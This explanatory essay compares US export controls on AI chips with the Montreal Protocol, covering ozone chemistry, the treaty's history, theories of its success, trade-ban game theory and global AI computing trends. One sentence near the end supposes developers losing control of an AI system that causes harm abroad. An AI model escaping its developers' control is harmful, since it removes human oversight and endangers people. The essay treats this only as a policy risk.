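# Export controls on AI chips compared with the Montreal Protocol

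## What are the ozone treaty and the chip controls?

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty under which every country has agreed to phase out a list of industrial chemicals, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The export controls on AI chips are American regulations, with counterparts in some allied countries. Since October 2022 they have restricted sales of the most powerful AI processors, and of the machines that make them, chiefly to China. The two are compared because both regulate a physical good by restricting its supply, although the Protocol grew out of a shared environmental danger and the chip controls out of a rivalry between two powers.

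### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. About 90% of it is in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres up, where it absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. CFCs were used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam because they hardly react with anything, and the same property lets them reach the ozone. *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (2022), from the Montreal Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel, explains that CFCs do not readily dissolve in rain or break down near the ground, so they build up until air currents carry them into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light then splits the CFC molecules and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).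 When the chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms join and release the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The chlorine atom can repeat this cycle and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. Over Antarctica, reactions on very cold clouds speed up the loss each spring and can remove as much as two-thirds of the ozone overhead, creating the "ozone hole".

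The gases' long lifetimes and global spread also shaped the politics. CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 52 years and CFC-12 of about 102. Most emissions came from the Northern Hemisphere, but the panel reports comparable amounts in the stratosphere of both hemispheres. Each country's emissions therefore damaged the ozone over other countries too, and no country could protect the ozone above it by cutting only its own use.

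### The treaty in outline

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed in 1974 that CFCs threatened the ozone layer. Twenty-six nations signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in 1985. It committed them to research, exchanging information and taking "appropriate measures", but did not require them to cut CFCs. British scientists reported ozone loss over Antarctica the same year.

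The cuts came with the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed on 16 September 1987 and which took effect in 1989. Its first terms, which look mild now, called for CFC production and consumption to fall by half by 1998, and for production and consumption of halons, the bromine compounds in fire extinguishers, to stop growing. The treaty defines consumption as a country's production plus its imports minus its exports, so a country that closed its factories and imported the same amount of the chemicals would cut its production but not its consumption.

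Those first terms would not have been enough to reduce the ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere. In the panel's projections, levels begin to fall only under the terms that the parties agreed in Copenhagen in 1992. In London in 1990, the parties had agreed to phase out the most damaging substances by 2000 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones. In Copenhagen, they brought the developed countries' deadline for CFCs forward from 2000 to 1996. Developing countries kept the later deadline and received money and technology to help them meet it. Industry moved first to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do far less harm to ozone, and the treaty is now phasing those out too. Developed countries ended nearly all HCFC production by 2020, and developing countries are to do so by 2030.

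In 2009 the Protocol became the first environmental treaty that every country had ratified. Its most recent amendment, adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016, extended it to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the next generation of substitutes, which do not deplete ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment cuts HFC production and consumption by more than 80% over about 30 years. By September 2025, 164 parties had ratified the amendment, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO).

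The Montreal Protocol's effects have been large but slow. World consumption of ozone-depleting substances fell by 98% between 1986 and 2008, according to a timeline from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Emissions fell less, by almost 80% between 1987 and 2022 by the panel's figures, partly because old refrigerators and foams continue to leak. The panel expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066. It also modelled a world without the treaty, in which emissions grow by an assumed 3% a year and the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere reach nearly ten times their 1980 level by the mid-2050s. Even much slower growth would have caused heavy losses of ozone.

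### What an AI chip is, and how one comes to exist

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic behind AI models, mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. The best-known kind, the graphics processing unit (GPU), was first designed to draw images on screens. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers found that GPUs also suited neural networks, the layered mathematical models that current AI uses.

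Training such a model means running data through it repeatedly and adjusting its numbers slightly each time. Developers need many chips because this takes so much arithmetic. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations and each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, which is about what Nvidia's H100 can sustain. One chip would need about 8,000 years to finish, but 30,000 chips sharing the work over fast connections would need a little over three months. The chips therefore have to be housed together in large data centres with a great deal of electric power. Similar data centres are then used to run the finished model for its users.

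No single company makes an AI chip from start to finish. A design firm such as Nvidia designs the circuits and sends them to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon in layers, using lithography machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines needed for the finest patterns, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Other manufacturers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it running. The foundry or a specialist firm then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. Other companies build the result into servers, which data-centre operators install by the thousand. A shortage at any stage delays every later stage, and a government that controls one stage can restrict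 supply of the finished product.

People who wanted to govern AI settled on chips for reasons set out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper contrasts chips with the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which anyone can copy and send across a border. It argues that computing hardware is detectable, because a cluster of thousands of chips is hard to hide; quantifiable; produced by a very concentrated supply chain; and excludable, meaning that a seller can keep it from a particular buyer. Excludability has a limit that has since become important, because a company that cannot buy chips can still rent time on them in another country's data centre and use them over a network, which lawyers call remote access.

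### Licences, and the reach of American law

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular good to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules on which civilian goods with military uses need a licence and decides on applications. Its officials refuse applications under a presumption of denial unless there is a strong reason to approve them, but applicants have a real chance under case-by-case review. The rules also cover transfers abroad, so a licence may be necessary to send a chip on from Singapore to China or to hand it to a new owner within Malaysia.

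Since November 2023, the licence requirement for advanced chips has depended on the buyer's headquarters as well as the chips' destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a sale needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, even when the buyer operates elsewhere. The regulations list these embargoed countries, which include China, as "Country Group D:5".

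The foreign direct product rule can apply American export controls even to chips that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan. Under the rule, a good that a foreign company makes abroad is subject to American export law if the company used certain American technology, software or equipment to make it. Advanced foundries depend on American design software and machines, so the rule generally covers their chips. In October 2023, BIS put two Chinese developers of advanced chips, with their subsidiaries, on its Entity List, a register of companies that need special permission to receive American goods. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that a foundry anywhere in the world would need a BIS licence before shipping chips it made for the listed companies. A foundry that ignored the rule would risk penalties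 and, worse for its business, the loss of the American tools it cannot work without.

American law can also apply to lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML, through the foreign direct product rule or a separate test that counts the American parts in a machine. But the Netherlands also licenses ASML's exports under its own law, and Washington has relied on persuading the Dutch government as well as on its own jurisdiction. The two countries' rules do not fully match. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, mentions proposals in the US Senate to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

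### What the controls cover in December 2026

The controls began with a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 7 October 2022, as it recounts in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). After many revisions, they cover chips, chipmaking tools, high-bandwidth memory and, most recently, remote access. The United States bars sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but for certain less powerful ones BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review in January 2026. A December 2024 rule covers chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, and with it BIS also set up new foreign direct product rules meant to impair the making of advanced chips in the countries it targets. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting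 GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November 2026 a seller has needed a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China, though it exempts many sales to American companies there. It also formally removed most of a January 2025 scheme for licensing chips worldwide, along with that scheme's control on trained models.

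### A limit on everyone, or on some

The treaty and the chip rules both restrict supply, but they differ in whose supply they cut. The Protocol required the United States, a major producer of CFCs, to end its own production on the same date as other developed countries. American chip rules don't limit how many accelerators Nvidia may sell at home or how many an American company may own. Such a limit would make little sense given the rules' purpose. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim was to keep others from exploiting sensitive technology in ways that threaten US national security, and it also promised to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology.

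Under the January 2026 licence conditions, published in the Federal Register, total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments of that chip to customers in the United States. This cap rises whenever American sales do. Chinese orders also may not take foundry capacity away from American buyers. By contrast, the Protocol measured a developed country's CFCs against what it had made and used in 1986, and lowered the permitted amount to zero.

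The Montreal Protocol also restricts trade with countries that have not joined, under Article 4 (UNEP, *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1987). But a country could escape that restriction by ratifying the treaty and accepting the same limits as everyone else. A Chinese AI company has no treaty to join, and it cannot get the chip controls lifted by making promises about how it will use the chips.

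The Montreal Protocol relies on restraint, limiting what every party makes or uses, while export controls on AI chips rely on denial, limiting what a rival can obtain. The Protocol is the standard example of successful restraint, and people usually attribute its success to features of the chemicals and the terms of the agreement, such as the small number of producers. AI chips share some of those features, but it is unclear whether the features still help when producers keep producing and the buyers they shut out have a strong incentive to build their own supply.

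## Why did the Montreal Protocol succeed?

Few people dispute that the Montreal Protocol worked, but people who have studied it disagree about why. Some credit skilled diplomacy, while others point to American self-interest, the penalty for staying out, the experts who advised the parties, or luck. The disagreement matters for chip controls because if the treaty worked because of favorable facts about refrigerants and spray cans, governments could copy its design for chips and still fail.

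### What the treaty has achieved

The phase-out of the chemicals is almost complete. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, reported that its head, Meg Seki, told governments in Kigali in November 2026 that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because the gases already in the air last for decades. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 over the rest of the world. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats those dates. It adds that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way from their peak, around 2000, to their level before the ozone hole. The executive summary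 of a new assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992. The ozone deficit in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons in 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, reaching 27.1 million square kilometres on 18 September. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to weather. An unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind around Antarctica, kept a larger area cold enough for the chlorine reactions that destroy ozone. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals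 had been at their 2000 levels.

A more serious qualification is that the Protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting substances used as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces this exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape into the air, and finds that industrial emissions are now slowing the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that feedstock emissions, together with space debris, could delay the recovery by up to a decade and push full restoration towards the 2070s. The Protocol would still succeed, but later, partly because of an exemption that seemed harmless when governments wrote it.

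### Governments acted before they had proof

Governments acted on CFCs before scientists had proved that the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, although a popular version of the story reverses that order. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre, in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000), calls the Protocol the first global environmental treaty to address a problem that was still theoretical. Molina and Rowland's warning rested on laboratory work and theory. Nobody had observed CFCs destroying ozone in the stratosphere or any resulting environmental damage.

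British scientists reported ozone loss over Antarctica two years before countries signed the Montreal Protocol, but scientists could not yet establish the cause. In September 1987, as delegates met in Montreal, research aircraft were still flying into the ozone hole to collect the measurements that tied it to chlorine. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators worked from models of global ozone and set the unexplained hole aside.

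The cost was uncertain too. American companies had done some research on substitutes, but most uses of CFCs had no known replacement, and any replacement was likely to be expensive. So governments agreed to the first cuts based on a plausible mechanism and a very large possible loss. Firm evidence followed within months, and it better explains why the parties moved from halving CFCs to abolishing them than why they first signed.

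### The American calculation

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the United States accepted a definite cost to prevent an unproven harm because it expected to gain far more than it paid. He relies on estimates from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which compared the treaty with the United States making the same cuts alone. Most of the estimated benefit is the monetary value of preventing deaths from skin cancer over many decades.

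| Billions of 1985 dollars | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties carry out the Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The United States makes the cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

By the agency's estimate, the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent, even if it had acted alone. The estimate depends on projected ozone loss and on the value officials put on a life, so the exact figures are uncertain. But even if the agency overstated the benefits tenfold, unilateral cuts would have returned more than $6 for every dollar spent. American benefits were about $2.2 trillion higher if other countries joined, at no extra cost to the United States, so the US government had a strong reason to recruit them.

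On these figures, the United States gained from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it did not face the social dilemma that usually makes international agreements fail. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* (Jagers, Harring and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of a social dilemma, which has two conditions: each actor does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, but all are worse off if everyone refuses than if everyone cooperates. The first condition did not hold for the United States.

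Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases. The United States stayed out of Kyoto because the projected costs to it were well above the projected benefits, and it had used roughly the same reasoning when it led the Montreal Protocol. Weighing costs against benefits explains American conduct very well, but it explains much less about other countries. A small country could leave the cuts to others and benefit from nearly the same ozone layer, and a poor one had more urgent things to spend money on. The European Community, whose producers exported much of their output, resisted deep cuts for most of the negotiations.

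### Persuasion, penalties and expert advice

Benedick's book is largely about how those other governments were persuaded. It describes American officials and scientists taking the evidence to foreign capitals, and Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, pressing delegations to compromise. Benedick concludes that scientists have to work closely with negotiators, that a major country has to be willing to move first, and that governments sometimes have to act before the science is settled. The book is a participant's account and is strongest on how the agreement was reached. It cannot show whether equally good diplomacy would have worked if CFCs had been ten times harder to replace.

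The economist Scott Barrett is more sceptical of persuasion. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he gives most weight to the treaty's ban on trade with non-members, which left countries worse off if they stayed out than if they joined.

In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, looks mainly at the years after 1987 and argues that the treaty's expert panels on technology did much to turn a modest first agreement into a full phase-out. Governments struggled to judge whether a factory could do without CFCs, because the people who knew worked for the companies that used them, and those companies had reason to exaggerate how hard it would be to replace them. The panels brought such specialists together to work out what was feasible for each use. Their reports gave governments grounds for tighter limits. Those limits gave companies more reason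 to look for alternatives, which the next reports could take into account.

Other evidence supports Parson on this. The parties set up four assessment panels at their first meeting and later merged two of them. DeSombre cites an example from the political scientist Owen Greene, in which representatives of oil and gas companies served on panels that studied how to do without halons. They then changed how their own companies fought fires, and eventually how the whole industry did. So the panels both advised governments and spread solutions among the people who would have to use them.

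Jagers and colleagues offer a more general reason why bodies like these matter. Two actors who deal with each other repeatedly can rely on trust and reputation. In a large group, nobody can watch everyone else or predict what they will do, so cooperation tends to need a third party to supply information and coordinate. The ozone treaty's secretariat, panels and committees all served this purpose.

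### DeSombre's case for design and luck

DeSombre calls the treaty "particularly remarkable" for how governments designed it, and "remarkably particular" because the problem suited them unusually well.

One explanation for the protocol's success is its two-step design. The Vienna Convention required so little that governments could join while they still disagreed about the science, and add binding cuts and further chemicals later. No one could have negotiated all of that in 1985, or even in 1987. The parties could also speed up existing cuts by a vote, without each country having to ratify the change.

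Much of the remaining flexibility came from routine committee work. The Protocol let countries keep using a substance for purposes the parties agreed were "essential", a term broad enough that it could have undermined the restrictions. In 1992 the parties created a procedure for judging applications, and they later rejected a number of them. DeSombre regards the ability to close gaps like this one without reopening the treaty as essential to the Protocol's success.

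Industry support was the other major reason the protocol succeeded, though it is hard to separate design from luck here. American companies already faced restrictions at home and expected more. They didn't want to bear costs that their foreign competitors escaped, so the main industry association and DuPont, the largest American CFC maker, backed international rules during the negotiations. Some of the main producers of the old chemicals were also the main inventors of the new ones, which DeSombre attributes partly to regulation and partly to "a happy coincidence". A company that lost its CFC business could therefore hope to sell the replacement to the same customers. If the substitutes had come from a different industry, the CFC makers would have had a strong reason to keep fighting.

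National governments added to the treaty's pressure with taxes. From 1990 the United States taxed each pound of a controlled chemical at $1.37 multiplied by its ozone depletion potential, the damage it does compared with the same weight of CFC-11. By 1995 the rate was $5.35, and many of the chemicals cost three times as much as they would have without the tax. This narrowed the price gap with substitutes, many of which sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced. Some writers credit taxes more than the treaty's limits for the phase-out. DeSombre responds that the taxes, particularly the American one, would probably not have existed without the international rules. That is plausible, but it also means that the treaty's text alone did not cause the phase-out.

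Then there is the luck. DeSombre names several ways in which ozone depletion was easier to deal with than the environmental problems likely to come after it:

- Scientists could resolve the uncertainty fairly quickly. The parties had to act on a theory for only a short time before evidence supported it.
- The chemicals were specific and human-made. Governments could list them by name and trace them to factories.
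- Their uses, though widespread, were confined. Engineers could take refrigeration, foam, solvents and fire-fighting one at a time, whereas almost every part of an economy burns fossil fuel.
- In the countries most responsible for the problem, governments could bring industry's interests into line with a phase-out relatively simply.

The protocol's success depended on both favourable circumstances and well-designed regulation. In the early 1980s the chemicals were just as specific and their uses just as confined, but no treaty limited production and DuPont had stopped looking for further substitutes. Governments later used the same two-step treaty structure for climate change, with a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but without the same favourable circumstances they had far less success.

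DeSombre argues that the deep change in industrial processes would have been inconceivable without international regulation. DuPont's timing supports this argument, since it resumed its research in 1986, when binding limits had become likely. Most of the richer countries finished their phase-outs ahead of schedule, which might suggest that the treaty required little that companies weren't about to do anyway, but DeSombre rejects this reading.

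In 2000, large developing countries could still have refused to give up the chemicals when their deadlines arrived, and DeSombre's article treats this as a greater danger than smuggling. A phase-out of 99.5% could not have happened if they had refused, so the later deadlines and financial help that brought those countries in look more important now than they could have then.

### Eight conditions for success

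These accounts overlap more than their differing emphases suggest, and together they give eight conditions for the protocol's success. The writers seldom distinguish clearly between necessary and helpful causes, so the labels below are based on how much of each argument depends on the condition.

1. A harm all parties share: every country suffers from the damage, whichever country causes it. This is necessary for Sunstein, because the American benefits depend on it, and for Benedick, whose diplomats needed a common danger to point to. For Barrett it is not enough, since a country can share the harm and still leave others to prevent it. DeSombre notes that protecting the atmosphere ranked low among poorer countries' concerns.

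2. Few producers: a small number of companies and governments control most of the supply. Jagers and colleagues give the general reason to think this helpful, which is that coordination gets harder as the number of actors grows, though they acknowledge that earlier studies of group size found mixed effects. DeSombre also treats it as helpful, in the sense that much depended on industry in the few countries most responsible.

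3. A countable good: officials can identify the controlled item and add up how much of it each country makes and trades. DeSombre comes closest to this in describing the chemicals as specific and human-made, and places that among the fortunate facts that made the problem easier, so it counts as helpful.

4. Substitutes: users can get the same service from something less harmful at a price they can bear. Parson and DeSombre both make this necessary for a complete phase-out. Neither thinks the substitutes had to be ready when governments signed.

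5. A reason to join: each country is better off inside the agreement than outside it. This is the necessary condition for Barrett, who finds the reason in the trade ban. On Sunstein's figures the United States needed no such inducement, so for Sunstein it matters mainly for other countries.

6. Help for poorer countries: those that can least afford the change get money, technology or extra time. DeSombre comes close to calling this necessary, since the treaty would eventually need these countries and there may have been no other reasonable way to attract them. Benedick also counts fair treatment of poorer countries among the main lessons of the negotiations.

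7. Reporting and compliance: each country discloses what it makes and uses, and the others respond when it misses its targets. For DeSombre this is helpful, as part of the secretariat's regular work. The argument of Jagers and colleagues gives it more weight, because actors are much less likely to break a promise when others can easily see what they are doing.

8. An adjustable schedule: the parties can tighten the limits as evidence and technology improve, without negotiating a new treaty. DeSombre and Parson both treat this as necessary, since the limits of 1987 were too weak to repair the ozone layer and the treaty's success came from what the parties did to them afterwards.

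## Does denying chips to rivals work like a limit that binds everyone?

The Montreal Protocol also denied goods to outsiders. Its Article 4 banned trade with non-members, and Scott Barrett credits that ban most for the treaty's success. So refusing to sell to some countries can be part of an arrangement that restrains everyone. Whether the chip controls can work the same way depends on whether the excluded country can do anything to end its exclusion, and whether the countries enforcing it accept limits themselves.

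### The ban on trade with non-members

The 1987 wording of UNEP's *Article 4* gave members a year from the treaty's entry into force to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. From 1993, developing-country members also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members. Richer members could still export, but under a separate article they could not subtract those exports when calculating their consumption, so each tonne they sold to a non-member used up part of their own allowance. Later amendments banned all members from exporting to non-members and extended the trade bans to more groups of chemicals.

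The ban went beyond the chemicals. Members had to list products that contained them, such as refrigerators and aerosol cans, and then stop importing those products from non-members. They also had to study whether to bar goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing any, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that experts found this impracticable, and the members never adopted it. Members also agreed to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and to offer no new subsidies, credits or insurance for exports of plants or equipment that would help non-members produce the chemicals. The American controls on chipmaking tools are likewise meant to stop the excluded country from building its own supply.

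In its current form, UNEP's *Article 4* lets members trade with a non-member despite the ban if a meeting of the parties finds that the country fully complies with the treaty's limits and it has supplied data to show this. A country that has joined the Protocol but has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical. Governments therefore couldn't accept only the mild terms of 1987 and still trade freely in the chemicals that later terms covered.

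The trade-policy researcher Duncan Brack records that negotiators later disagreed about whether the ban was mainly meant to bring more countries into the treaty or to stop production from moving to countries outside it. Barrett's explanation of why the ban worked depends on both effects.

### From free riding to coordination

An international limit on pollution tempts each country to free ride, benefiting from other countries' cuts without making its own. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a trade ban against non-members makes each country prefer to join if a significant number of others have joined. The problem then becomes one of coordination, in which each country wants to do what the others are doing.

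*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) gives a numerical version of this argument. Its model covers any trade penalty that countries attach to a shared benefit, and the paper cites the Protocol as a treaty with this design. The model has five identical countries. A country that refuses to cut its pollution keeps a private benefit of 5 points. A country that cuts loses those 5 points but gives every country, itself included, 2 points. Refusing therefore leaves a country 3 points better off, whatever the others do. Yet each country gets 10 points if all five cut and only 5 if all five refuse.

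Trade adds 3 points for each partner when the border between them is open and nothing when it is closed. Let *k* be the number of the other four countries that have joined the treaty.

- Without a trade ban, everyone trades with everyone, which is worth 12 points. Joining gives a country 2(*k* + 1) + 12, and staying out gives it 5 + 2*k* + 12.
- With a trade ban, members trade only with members, and non-members only with non-members. Joining gives 2(*k* + 1) + 3*k*, and staying out gives 5 + 2*k* + 3(4 − *k*).

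| Other countries that have joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade ban: join | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| No trade ban: stay out | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| Trade ban: join | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Trade ban: stay out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Without the ban, staying out is always worth 3 points more than joining. With the ban, joining is better when 2 + 5*k* is greater than 17 − *k*, where *k* is the number of other countries that have joined. That happens when *k* is above 2.5, so a country gains by joining once at least three of the other four have joined.

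The tipping point depends on how much trade is worth. If open trade with each partner is worth only 1 point, a country gains by joining only when all four others have joined. If it is worth less than 0.75 points, a country never gains by joining, because even if it lost trade with all four partners, it would lose less than the 3 points it saves by refusing to cut.

The ban also leaves a second stable outcome in which nobody joins. A country that joins alone gets 2 points instead of 17, so no one wants to go first. Treaties deal with this by taking effect only after enough countries have ratified. The Protocol required at least eleven ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. There is some evidence that the mechanism worked as predicted. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Wagner, which found that early ratifications caused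 other countries to ratify because of the trade restriction.

They also ran the game with students at two German universities, with 20 groups of five in each version. In one version, a single player could impose the trade penalty on the whole group. When trade was worth a lot, 19 groups tried the penalty and 15 of them coordinated very well. When trade was worth little, all 20 tried it and fewer than half succeeded. In another version, the penalty applied only if enough players voted for it, and those who did had to make the cuts themselves. Three-quarters of these groups coordinated even when trade was worth little. The players were students and the stakes were small, but the results support bans that countries adopt together, with obligations for those who vote for them. The United States began the chip controls on its own and accepted no limit in return.

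### Why countries believed the threat

Trade bans also hurt the countries that impose them, so an outsider may doubt that a threatened ban will be carried out. Barrett argues that members of the Protocol had a strong reason to carry out theirs, because they feared leakage, the movement of production to countries without limits. A member that had closed its own CFC factories did not want a non-member to open new ones and sell to its customers. According to Barrett, the threat was so believable that members never had to carry it out. When Russia later warned that it would miss its targets, an implied threat to restrict its trade was enough to make it change course.

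The model treats all countries as identical, but they differed. The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it didn't need a trade ban to make it join. It could count as one of the first members, and the ban then mattered for governments with more to lose.

Barrett argues that a threat like this also has to be fair. Sanctions are acceptable against free riders, who would benefit from the cuts and leave others to pay for them. They are harder to justify against a country that has no interest in the problem. The Protocol addressed this objection by covering developing countries' extra costs. Barrett (2009) adds in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* that the ban was legitimate because every party had a voice in the process that produced it.

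### China has nothing to join

A country facing the Protocol's trade ban could compare the last two rows of the table and decide whether to join. The chip controls offer China no equivalent of joining. Even if the Chinese government capped the size of every training run in the country and let inspectors check, the licensing rules would treat its companies as they do now, because the rules depend on where a buyer has its headquarters.

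The controls harm China for being outside the group, but China can't escape that harm by changing its conduct. Its best response is to reduce the harm by manufacturing its own chips, buying through intermediaries or renting computing power abroad. Getting more countries to take part doesn't help either. In Barrett's model, each new member makes joining more attractive to those still outside, whereas each new country that refuses to sell chips to China gives it another reason to build its own.

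The ban on selling chips to China encourages production there, whereas the Montreal Protocol's trade ban discouraged CFC production outside the treaty. A chemical company that moved its CFC production to a non-member country lost access to customers in member countries, and it had fewer customers left as membership grew. Chinese chipmakers sell mainly at home, where the export controls have removed much of their strongest foreign competition. The controls on chipmaking tools are meant to hold back Chinese production.

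A defender of the controls could fairly answer that this is deliberate. The United States wants China to have less computing power for military and intelligence use, and a promise of good behaviour would not achieve that, even if inspectors could verify it. But then the ozone treaty is a poor precedent for the policy, because the Protocol's trade ban was meant to get countries to accept a limit, and the chip controls have no limit for China to accept.

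### Harm to everyone, or harm to one side

Ozone depletion harms all countries, which is the first reason Barrett lists for why it was easier to deal with than climate change. In the model, each cut is worth 2 points to everyone, no matter who makes it. The United States and China each gained when the other stopped making CFCs.

Military advantage is different, because it depends on the gap between two countries. If a rival's AI improves its cyberattacks or weapons, the harm to the United States depends largely on whether American AI has improved as much. A cut in AI development by either the United States or China would help the other, so each government wants the other to cut and doesn't want to cut first. Rivals can still agree on equal limits that bind them both when each is spending heavily just to keep level, and this is the usual basis of arms control.

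AI may also cause harms that are more like ozone loss. A criminal group could use a powerful model to attack computer networks in many countries, or developers could lose control of a system that then causes damage far away. For these dangers, the data centre's location matters much less, because an accident in an American one could hurt people in China, and vice versa. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so a policy aimed at China leaves most of this risk in place.

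People who compare the chip controls with the Protocol often have shared harms in mind, but the rules' stated purpose is national security, which is mostly about relative harms. Denying chips to a rival makes sense against a relative harm, at least in principle, because the aim is to weaken the rival, but it can be only part of an answer to a shared harm.

### World computing capacity under the controls

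If the controls worked as a limit on the world's total AI computing capacity, that total would have stopped growing or at least slowed sharply. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Luke Emberson found that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, based on the research group Epoch AI's estimates from chip sales. Growth at that pace over the four years since the first controls would multiply the total more than a hundredfold.

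Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, which Epoch AI links to the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to the arrival of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

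Raw computing power may also understate the change. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity to run AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, rose 4.6 times in a year while computing power rose 2.6 times. Newer chips run agents more efficiently than their arithmetic speed would suggest.

The controls never aimed to reduce the world's total AI computing power, so none of this means that they have failed. But it does show that denying chips to one country can do little about a danger that depends on the total. About 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If tighter controls halved that share and nobody else bought the chips, the total would be 5% smaller. Growing 2.6-fold a year, it would make up the difference in about three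 weeks.

Other buyers would probably take the chips that export controls keep from China. AI chips have been scarce for years, and a foundry that cannot fill a Chinese order can use the same production line for an American one. Under the Montreal Protocol's measure of consumption, a chip that stays in the United States instead of going to China raises American consumption by as much as it lowers China's. The January 2026 licence conditions make this outcome more likely by giving American buyers priority.

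### Buying time and limiting misuse

Denying chips to rivals may be worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce the total number of chips. One argument is that if denial keeps American developers well ahead, they can delay a risky model for months to test it without a Chinese competitor overtaking them. In a close race, they might lose the lead by waiting that long.

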